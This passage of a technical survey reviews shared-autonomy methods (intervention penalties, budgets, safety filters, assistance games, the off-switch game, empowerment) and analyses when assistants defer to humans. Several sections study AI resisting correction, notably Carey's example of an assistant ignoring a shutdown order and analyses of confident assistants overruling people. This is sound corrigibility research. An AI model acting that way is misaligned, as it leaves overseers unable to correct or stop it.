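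Spreading c over the steps of a run gives a target rate, c′, and after each step training adjusts the penalty by

λ ← λ − α(c′ − I)

where α is a small learning rate. Take a target rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a current penalty of 2. If the assistant intervenes, then I = 1 and the penalty becomes 2 − 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = 2.009. If it leaves the next action alone, then I = 0 and the penalty becomes 2.009 − 0.01 × (0.1 − 0) = 2.008. One intervention raises the penalty by as much as nine steps of restraint lower it, so the penalty settles only when the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten. The user states the rate, and training finds the price that produces it.

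Tan and colleagues tested the three methods on Lunar Lander with four simulated humans, and on Super Mario Bros. with one simulated human that sometimes pressed the wrong button. For each setting, they trained ten assistants and ran each one 100 times. In almost every comparison, the fixed penalty needed the fewest interventions to reach a given return. In Super Mario, it came close to the optimal return while intervening in only 21% of steps.

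This result weakens the case against penalties, but it required a search. Tan and colleagues trained assistants at 13 different penalties between 0 and 50 for Lunar Lander and at eight between 0 and 5 for Super Mario. A fixed penalty can evidently work very well once someone has found the right value, and a simulated human, unlike a real one, can repeat the task as many times as the search requires.

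The assistant trained with the adaptive penalty intervened often at every target rate, even 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so it could not serve users who want very little help. In theory the penalty would keep rising until the intervention rate came down, but training makes one small adjustment per step while the policy is also changing, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not solve the problem exactly. Their printed update rule also lacks the floor at zero that the constrained problem requires. Without a floor, a long period below the target rate would make λ negative and turn the penalty into a bonus for intervening. That would fit their observation that the method encourages intervention whenever the rate is below the target, though their code may well include a floor.

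On Lunar Lander, the hard budget did about as well as Reddy and colleagues' method for three of the simulated humans but extremely badly for the slow-reacting one, which took many more steps to finish and so needed a larger budget. None of these comparisons involved real people, so they show which method uses interventions most efficiently, but not whether a person who asks for 10% would be content with the 10% that the assistant chooses.

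### When a price and a limit come to the same thing

Suppose an assistant could usefully intervene four times in a run, with gains in return of 9, 6, 4 and 2. A price of 5 per intervention and a cap of two interventions lead to the same choices, provided that the assistant can foresee the whole run. They part as soon as the runs differ:

| Gains available | Price of 5 each | Cap of two |
|---|---|---|
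| 9, 6, 4, 2 | takes 9 and 6 | takes 9 and 6 |
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | takes all four | takes 9 and 8 |
| 4, 2 | takes none | takes both |

A fixed penalty per intervention sets the minimum benefit each one must achieve, whereas a cap only limits how many there can be. As a result, the capped assistant withholds help worth 7 and 6 from the driver on a bad day and intervenes twice for little benefit on a good day.

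A budget of interventions is dangerous because real assistants cannot foresee how a run will go. Suppose an assistant has one intervention left. Using it now would gain 4, but there is a 2% chance of a later emergency in which it would gain 100. Saving it is worth 2 on average, so a well-trained assistant uses it now and, in one run out of 50, has none left for the emergency. If the chance of an emergency is 5%, saving the intervention is worth 5, so the assistant withholds useful help in every run, even though the emergency never comes in 19 runs out of 20. With no budget and a penalty of 3 per intervention, the assistant would help both now and in any emergency, because each gain exceeds the penalty.

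Some limits on intervention can't be reproduced by penalizing the assistant for intervening. Ramirez and colleagues show that if the problem is convex, which roughly means that each further intervention brings a smaller gain than the one before, some penalty gives the same solution as the limit. Otherwise there may be no such penalty. Suppose an assistant can learn only three behaviours. It can do nothing, for a return of 0; steady the car in bends, intervening 10% of the time for a return of 30; or take over whole manoeuvres, intervening 30% of the time for a return of 100. A 10% cap selects steadying the car in bends. A penalty per percentage point of intervention never does, because taking over is best when the penalty is below about 3.3 and doing nothing is best when it is above.

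Even the cap must apply to every run to make the assistant choose to help in bends. If it applies to the average over many runs, as in Tan and colleagues' adaptive method, the assistant could take over manoeuvres in a third of the runs and do nothing in the rest. It would still intervene 10% of the time on average, and its average return would be 33 instead of 30. A driver who had asked for 10% would hardly expect so much intervention in some runs and none in most.

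### Intervening only when every goal agrees

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* that an assistant should be penalized only for unnecessary interventions, rather than for every intervention. In their method, interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), the assistant replaces the human's action only when its own action is better for every goal the human might have. IDA uses no intervention penalty or budget.

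To decide when the assistant may intervene, McMahan and colleagues train an expert that can see the goal, which gives them a value for any action under any goal. At each step, the assistant compares its action with the human's under every candidate goal, scoring +1 where its own is better and −1 where it is worse. It intervenes only if the average is exactly 1. Their version of Lunar Lander has nine possible landing sites. If the human's action is better for just one of them, the average is (8 − 1)/9, or about 0.78, and the human's action stands. Only the sign of each comparison matters, so the scale of the reward has no effect.

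The assistant's proposals come from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from an expert's actions. It takes the human's command, with some noise added, and produces a similar command that an expert might have given.

Under this rule, the assistant helps only when the driver's action would be a mistake under any goal. It helps a driver who is about to hit the wall, but not one who wants to pass the car ahead and brakes too early, because braking would suit a driver who meant to stay behind. Dream2Assist tries to help with mistakes like early braking by inferring the driver's objective, but it may infer the wrong one.

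McMahan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on performance:

J(with assistant) ≥ J(human alone) − β · R · (γ/(1 − γ))² · D

Here β is a weighted rate of intervention, R is the range of the reward in a single step, γ is the discount factor and D is the average difference between the assistant's policy and the human's. If the assistant never intervenes, β is zero and the human loses nothing. This supports the paper's claim that the assistant will not harm a near-perfect human.

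For anyone else the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the squared factor is 9,801. If R is 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 100, so the bound is informative only when β times D is below about 0.01.

A companion bound compares the rule with leaving the assistant active all the time, and its proof has a gap. The proof assumes that whenever the assistant holds back, the human's action is at least as good as the assistant's for every goal, but the rule guarantees this only for at least one goal. The values in the comparison also assume that an expert acts from the next step on, when in fact the human does, and a novice may be unable to handle a position that an expert could exploit.

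The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Eight people with no experience of the game attempted 90 landings under each of three conditions, without knowing which condition they were in:

| Condition | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Assistant always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

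The always-active assistant prevented more crashes, but it kept some people from landing at all and made others land in the wrong place. IDA intervened mostly at the start, when the game gives the spacecraft a random push, and near touchdown. At both points, the right correction hardly depends on the landing site.

McMahan and colleagues also compared their rule with Tan and colleagues' penalty, using simulated humans and the same type of network. An erratic pilot landed successfully in 58% of runs with the penalized assistant and in 83% with the rule. For a slow-reacting pilot, the figures were 76% and 96%. However, McMahan and colleagues report only one result per pilot for the penalty, even though the penalty's performance depends heavily on its weight. The rule is also more practical because the designer can prepare it once for everybody, while a penalized assistant has to train with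 a particular human or a stand-in.

The list of goals need not be exact. On a simulated two-jointed arm, an erratic pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with IDA. When the assistant used randomly sampled positions instead of the real goals, the pilot still hit 2.9. But any goal on the list can block an intervention, so a longer list can only make the assistant intervene less.

### Safety filters

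A safety filter checks each command just before the machine carries it out and changes any that would lead to danger, without assuming anything about the human's goal. In shared control, this is useful even when both parties are competent. If an operator steers a robot left around an obstacle while the assistant steers right, the average of the two commands goes straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the limit after blending, to the command the robot will follow. Guler and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, a penalty for coming close to obstacles, makes safety only one consideration among several. Their filter reduced the time the robot spent violating its safety limits and kept it further from obstacles, with no loss in task performance.

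The racing filter that d'Oleire Uquillas describes comes from *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025). Its safety margin is the car's distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest rival, whichever is smaller, and is negative once the car has left the track or hit something. Oh and colleagues use this margin to define two quantities. V(x) is the smallest future margin from state x if every command is the safest one available. Q(x, u) is the smallest future margin from state x if the car first carries out command u and then follows the safest commands. Because Q is a distance rather than a sum of rewards, a limit on it has a physical meaning.

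At each step, the filter chooses the command u that is closest to the driver's and satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 × V(x)

Suppose V is 2 metres. The filter passes on any command that would leave at least 1.4 metres after the next step. If the driver brakes so late that only 1 metre would remain, the filter adjusts the command just enough to leave 1.4. The margin can shrink at every step but never reaches zero. Because the filter acts 30 times a second, and ten steps at the limit would reduce 2 metres to about 6 centimetres, a driver can still race close to the edge.

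The factor of 0.7 is also tuned, but unlike a penalty weight, it does not trade safety against anything else. A higher factor makes the filter act earlier and more smoothly, but also makes it change more of the driver's input. Oh and colleagues chose 0.7 by trying the filter themselves, and a later test with a simulated driver supported the choice.

In theory, the car always stays in states from which it can remain safe, but the filter relies on a neural network to estimate Q. Training the network took more than three weeks in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. When Oh and colleagues let the filter search all possible commands for the safe one closest to the driver's, errors in the estimate made the results unsatisfactory. The final version considers only commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the safest one, so it finds the smallest change in that direction, which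 may not be the smallest overall.

The study compared it with a last-resort filter, which uses the same estimate but does nothing until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. Eighty-three people drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with one of the filters or with none, and finally for another five without help. The study measured departures from the track, collisions, the size of the changes to the driver's input and the jerkiness of the ride. Participants also rated confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction.

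With the human-centred filter, failures fell almost to zero. Drivers using it left the track significantly less often than drivers without help, but the reduction in collisions was not significant. Oh and colleagues had not trained the filter against hostile rivals, because overtaking would be impossible if a rival might swerve into the car at any moment. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

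The human-centred filter was active for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but its average change was smaller (0.184 against 0.305). If these averages cover only the moments of intervention, the total change was nearly the same, at 0.056 per moment of driving for the human-centred filter and 0.060 for the last-resort filter. Which filter defers more therefore depends on the measure: the last-resort filter does by a count of interventions, such as Tan and colleagues use, and the human-centred filter does by the size of each change.

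Drivers with the human-centred filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, which agrees with the measure of size. The human-centred filter also acts earlier and takes account of the driver's command, so size may not be the whole explanation. Drivers with this filter did not feel significantly less in control than unassisted drivers, but with 25 to 29 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

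### Who prevails when the limits conflict

The racing filter guarantees safety by always keeping the safest command available, even if that command completely overrules the driver. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) instead guarantees that an aircraft's pilot can always have full control, because switching the automation off satisfies every limit at every moment. No assistant can offer both guarantees to a person steering towards the wall. A hard budget also leaves the human in control in that situation once it has run out.

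Uzun and Yildiz are concerned with faulty assistants. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system with fixed authority and faulty sensor data intervened repeatedly, with catastrophic results. A limit that adapts to the situation may not prevent this, because the assistant helps to create the situation. Suppose a system permits whatever assistance keeps the pilot's workload within a normal range, and continuously calculates that range from the flight. A faulty assistant disturbs the flight, the range shifts to fit the disturbed flight, and the system keeps permitting the assistance that caused the disturbance.

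Their remedy is to run a model of the same flight without assistance alongside the real one. The model sets the acceptable range, and a further limit stops the real flight from straying too far from the modelled one. In simulations of an F-16 holding its pitch, this kept the limits from drifting under four kinds of severely unsafe assistance. The method needs a good model of what the pilot would have done alone, and in these tests the pilot was a simple linear model.

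## Sharing the human's whole reward: deference that comes from uncertainty

Penalties, budgets and filters all make a capable assistant do less than it could. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a nearly opposite approach, in which the assistant shares the human's entire reward and faces no penalty for its actions, but is unsure what that reward is. The assistant should then defer wherever the human knows better, because deferring there earns more reward.

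### One reward that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a Markov game in which both players receive the same reward:

R_H = R_A = R(x, h, a; θ)

Here θ stands for whatever is particular to this human and affects the reward, such as whether a driver wants to pass. The human knows θ from the start. The assistant has only a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ, and updates it as it watches the human act. Later papers call this an *assistance game*. It is fully cooperative, and the players differ only in what they know.

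An assistant that shares a person's reward is rewarded when that person gets what they want. If the person makes coffee every morning, the assistant should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although the designer rewards neither directly. In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. An assistant that assumes the human is acting as if alone would learn from this only that θ is below 0.5, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the assistant concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The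 human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. People therefore have reason to act differently when they have an assistant, and an assistant that ignores this will misread their choices.

### Why an uncertain assistant waits

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces deference to a single decision. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the assistant off.

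Suppose U, the action's value to the human, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Acting is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the human always judges correctly, waiting yields +1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Waiting is better because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm, so the assistant has a reason to defer without any bonus for deferring.

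With a human like this, the advantage of waiting over the assistant's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the assistant's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks that U could be either good or bad. The result depends on the human responding to U. If the assistant regards the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting can never beat the better of the other two options.

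The advantage of asking first shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks her benefit could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, booking outright is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains little by it.

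### How often the human may be wrong

That half-point doesn't leave much room for human error. Go back to an action worth +1 or −1, and let p be the probability that it is good and e the probability that the human makes the wrong call. Waiting earns +1 when the action is good and the human allows it, and −1 when it is bad and the human allows it by mistake:

waiting = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e
acting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

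When the odds favour the action, the assistant defers if and only if the human's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the probability that the assistant would be wrong to act.

| Chance the action is good | Acting | Waiting, human never wrong | Waiting, human wrong 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 20% |
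| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1% |

An assistant that is 99% sure will overrule a person who is right 95% of the time. An assistant that is completely certain will overrule anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model, where an assistant working with a fallible human keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

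Neth points out that the assistant can also make the mistake, because it might mishear a "yes" as a "no". In the first hotel example, Rob should still ask unless he expects to misunderstand Alice about 31% of the time. In the second, a 1.2% chance of misunderstanding her is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

Real people err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a human whose chance of allowing the action rises smoothly with U. If the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

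Δ = σ² × (average steepness of the human's response to U) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the assistant's best guess)

The assistant has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human is discerning, and less when it has a strong expectation or the human makes frequent corrections. Their example of when the assistant should not wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler pressing a big red button would be very weak evidence about whether the car was doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

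In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating that uncertainty to make the assistant more deferential made it wait more and help less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. So uncertainty has a correct value, unlike the weight on a penalty, and setting it higher or lower makes the assistant less valuable.

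### What obedience costs

Most people give some bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates what an assistant loses by following every order. In the paper's model, the human orders an action at each step and the assistant decides whether to carry it out. An action has several features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the wall, and θ gives the weight of each feature in the reward. The assistant has to learn θ from the orders.

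An assistant that always obeys cannot do better than the person giving the orders. An assistant that averages over the plausible values of θ and picks the best action for that average does at least as well in every round, and does better overall unless the human never errs. As it learns, it ends up following only the right orders. The eventual gain is largest with the most error-prone humans, but it takes longer to achieve because their orders reveal less about what they want.

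This argument for disobedience assumes that the assistant's list of features is complete. Suppose a driver takes a bend slowly because a passenger feels sick, but the assistant's model includes only lap time and distance from the wall. If another line through the bend is both faster and further from the wall, no sensible weighting of those two features makes the driver's choice the best one, so the assistant will treat it as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, assistants with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than an assistant that obeyed blindly. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) notes that an assistant with an incomplete model of preferences keeps making suboptimal choices indefinitely, so more experience does not fix the problem.

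One of the replies from Milli and colleagues is to give the assistant too many features rather than too few. Irrelevant features made their assistant more obedient than a perfect model would have, but it still eventually outperformed an assistant that always obeyed. Another is to have the assistant act on the single θ that best fits the human's orders, instead of averaging over a prior. This assistant follows a first order whenever any θ could justify it, and it behaves the same even if it misjudges how error-prone the human is.

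The assistant can also use that readiness to follow a first order to test its model. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks how often a model fitted to each order alone would have chosen the same action. If the actions don't almost always match, the model is probably missing something, and the assistant keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them after the first ten orders when none were. But it can only detect what those ten orders reveal, so it would not protect a driver whose passenger falls ill on the eleventh lap.

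Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that no such repair is enough if deference depends on the whole model being right. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal chance, but only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the assistant values the risky action at 54 when it is worth −50. It then takes that action against orders and ignores the instruction to shut down, because nothing the human could reveal about θ would make the action look bad. This happens 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the average reward, a loss larger than everything the human can gain in the other cases.

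If the programmers instead hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown command, the human can earn 0.9 on average. Carey therefore prefers shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify. Like a safety filter, this limits the assistant, but an assistant with a faulty reward may avoid the situations in which the command works.

### An assistant that knows more than the human

In the off-switch game, the human has all the relevant information about the action, but a driver rarely does, because a car's sensors can measure tyre slip before the driver feels it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an assistant with private information may do better by acting without permission, even if the human is perfectly rational.

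In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs either an old or a new operating system, which only the human knows, and the assistant has code written for one of the two, which only the assistant can tell. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, and the pair earns an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code when it is the wrong choice does little harm, but asking about old code leads the human to refuse code that would have worked.

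Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. Short of that, a better-informed human can lead the best assistant to defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for a shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Both are hard to meet when the human is driving in traffic.

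### Becoming sure of the wrong thing

As the assistant gathers evidence, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses this objection, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The loss of deference may be harmless if the assistant has learned the human's reward correctly, but it is dangerous if the assistant has finished learning and is wrong. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes.

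This can happen well short of certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks, with two blocks left to place. The shape the person wants needs both at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that models people as if they were working alone expects this move with certainty for the first shape and half the time for the second. If it began with belief b in the shape the person wants, its new belief is

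2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, the result is 0.46, so the robot still favours the wrong shape and completes it. Putting a block on top would not have helped, since the robot would then have placed the last one at the side. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop the robot from completing that shape.

The remedy is for the robot to treat the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have shown it by building upwards, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a class of games like this one, the human can then convey any goal in one step, whatever the robot believed before. As in the paperclip argument, this puts the human back in control without a penalty or a veto. However, real disagreements on a race track seldom involve just two clear alternatives.

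### Building houses without seeing the plan

Until recently, assistance games were mostly small, with around ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to a building task based on the video game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

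PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, the assistant doesn't know what the house should look like, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. The clearest lesson from these mistakes is not to build, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. An uncertain assistant that can't work out the goal therefore ends up much like one with a very heavy intervention penalty, because it defers to the human without being useful.

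Laidlaw and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, which helped a little. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks that it could place instead. A fully shared reward removes this incentive, because the assistant is rewarded equally for blocks placed by either of them.

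The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network has four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block that belongs at each position, and a prediction of the human's next action. During training, the assistant searches through possible sequences of moves, as the chess program AlphaZero does. It uses the predicted blocks to estimate the reward of each move and the predicted human action to estimate what happens next.

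The assistant's performance also depends on the simulated human it trains with. Assistants performed worst when trained with programs that only maximised the reward, which built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The best simulated human combined some planning with a network that imitated five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions. Working alone, it had finished 75% of a house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

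For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants in the way that companies build many language-model assistants. One learned to predict a human builder's next action without seeing the plan. The other started from that model and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. They tested everything on houses that had not appeared in training:

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
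|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

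Sixteen people then each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated an expert, and with a human expert who could not see the plan. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to correction. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

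This is good evidence that an assistant can help real people while unsure of their goal, and that it can learn from a correction about more than the one block. The evidence about deference is weaker. The two players had separate bodies and could undo each other's work, so a disagreement set them back only a block or two. In a car, the human and the assistant share one steering wheel, and a collision can't be undone. The participants also had a fixed plan on the screen, so the study could not show what happens when someone changes their mind after the assistant has become confident.

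*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the human and assistant together earn at least about 63% of the reward that the best joint policies would have earned. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which few drivers will do.

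### Uncertainty that fades and a price that stays

Adding an intervention penalty to the off-switch game lowers the assistant's reward whenever it acts without waiting for the human. Suppose the assistant is certain that an action is worth +1, and the human wrongly stops good actions 5% of the time. Before any penalty, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.95. An assistant that shares the human's whole reward acts, because acting is worth 0.05 more. An assistant that also has a penalty of 0.1 waits, even though it is certain the action is good. If the action is worth 100 instead, acting is worth 5 more than waiting, which exceeds the penalty, so both assistants act.

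Supporters of assistance games would count that first case against the penalty. The person is about to make a mistake, and the penalty makes the assistant stand by even though it knows what the person wants. Their design has no penalty weight to tune, and it lets the assistant help fully once the goal is clear. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an extreme version of the alternative, a household robot that asks whether to shut down before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. Nobody would keep such a robot, even though it would never do anything unwanted.

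The argument for the semi-cooperative reward is that the assistant may be certain and wrong. The penalty applies even if the assistant has the wrong probabilities, the wrong list of features or the wrong idea of how often people err. With the sick passenger, an assistant without a penalty corrects the driver's line as far as its mistaken model recommends, while a penalised one corrects it less and leaves small departures alone. But the penalty only protects against the assistant's errors when it believes little reward is at stake. In Carey's game, the assistant believes the risky action is worth 54, so a penalty light enough to permit ordinary help would not stop it.

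*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues against both designs because each has the assistant maximise a single sum. It proves that no single reward can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every situation of a certain class. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with deference ahead of the task. The class includes situations in which agents can rewrite their own reward, which are very different from those a steering assistant faces. But the proposal would also deal with the action worth 54, because no amount of task reward could outweigh a higher-priority command to stop.

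The two arrangements can also be combined. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) concerns how language-model assistants decide when to ask a question. Its shared reward is the value of reaching the user's goal minus a penalty for the actions of both user and assistant. A designer of shared control could likewise treat a driver's dislike of being overridden as part of θ. The penalty for intervening would then depend on the driver, high for someone who values driving without help and close to zero for someone who only wants to get home. The assistant would have to learn this penalty from behaviour, like the rest of θ, and if it wrongly concluded that a driver didn't mind being overridden, it would intervene as freely as if there were no penalty.

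## Rewarding the human's power to act instead of a guessed goal

An assistant that has to guess what a person wants can guess wrong. Some researchers therefore leave the goal out of the reward and instead reward the assistant for keeping many outcomes within the person's reach, so that the person can pick one. If heavy boxes block a corridor, such an assistant moves them and lets the person walk. IDA also avoids picking a goal, but only when deciding whether to override a command.

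*Empowerment Is (Almost) All We Need*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only has to empower people. Whatever people want, they can pursue it better with more ability to affect the world, so an assistant that increases this ability should help almost anyone.

### Counting outcomes in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave the idea a formula in 2005. The *empowerment* of a person in state x is

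E(x) = max over p of I(h; x′)

where h is a sequence of the person's actions, x′ is the state that follows it, and p gives the probability of each sequence. I is the *mutual information*, the uncertainty about x′ minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The maximum over p serves only to score the state, and nobody expects the person to act that way.

A person in a hallway with doors to four rooms always reaches the room they choose. If they are equally likely to choose each room, an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where they will end up, and learning their choice removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 bits. With two doors shut, it is 1 bit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that when outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. A fifth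 door into one of the same rooms therefore wouldn't increase the person's empowerment.

The person's power to act also depends on how reliably they reach the room they choose. If they end up in the wrong room one time in ten, a choice between two rooms counts for only 0.53 bits. If a coin toss decides the room, the choice counts for zero bits, even though the person could still end up in either room.

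If an assistant cancels everything the driver does, steering has no effect on the car's path, so the driver's empowerment is zero however freely the car can move. Rewarding the assistant for the driver's empowerment can therefore discourage overriding without penalizing corrections for their size. It can also favour a large correction that stops a skid, because a sliding car barely responds to its driver.

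### A bonus for the pilot's options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), add the human's empowerment to an ordinary task reward:

R_A = R_task + c · E_human

They first compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid, where blocks trapped a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. With the person trapped in the centre, 100 trials gave these results:

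| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. The empowering assistant never got stuck like this, but its help took almost twice as many steps as help based on a short, correct list of possible goals.

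Du and colleagues ran a test with real people in Lunar Lander, using an assistant that built on Reddy and colleagues' method. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so they simulated ten runs of random commands from each state and measured the variance of the lander's final positions. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose c = 0.001.

Twenty people then flew 50 episodes with this assistant and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. On a seven-point scale, they agreed significantly more strongly that the assistant with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated it higher for giving them enough control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175). The study therefore provides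 stronger evidence that the bonus helps people than that it leaves them in control, which was much of its appeal. In several comments, participants said the assistant steadied the lander but left them less use of the side thrusters.

The substitute measure may be part of the problem. It scores where random commands could take the lander, which reflects how controllable the lander is more than who controls it. An assistant that held the lander steady against the pilot's wishes could still score well.

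### Why a heavy bonus prevents landing

When Du and colleagues set the weight too high, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a lander can reach many more places from the air than it can after landing.

Suppose a landing earns 100 points, hovering gives the pilot 2 bits more per step than standing on the ground, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. If the bonus has weight c and there is no discounting, hovering earns an extra 2,000c points, which exceeds the landing reward once c is above 0.05. At c = 0.001 the bonus is 2 points, which may favour a steady descent over a wild one but is too small to outweigh the landing reward. Doubling the length of the run halves the weight at which hovering beats landing. As with an intervention penalty, the right weight also depends on the scale of the task reward. The value 0.001 can't be carried over to another machine, because it multiplies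 a variance in lander positions.

A racing car would need a similar balance. Crashing ends the driver's options, so an empowerment bonus would discourage crashes even without a collision penalty. But finishing the race also ends those options, so the task reward for finishing has to outweigh the bonus for staying on the track.

### Rewarding the influence a person actually has

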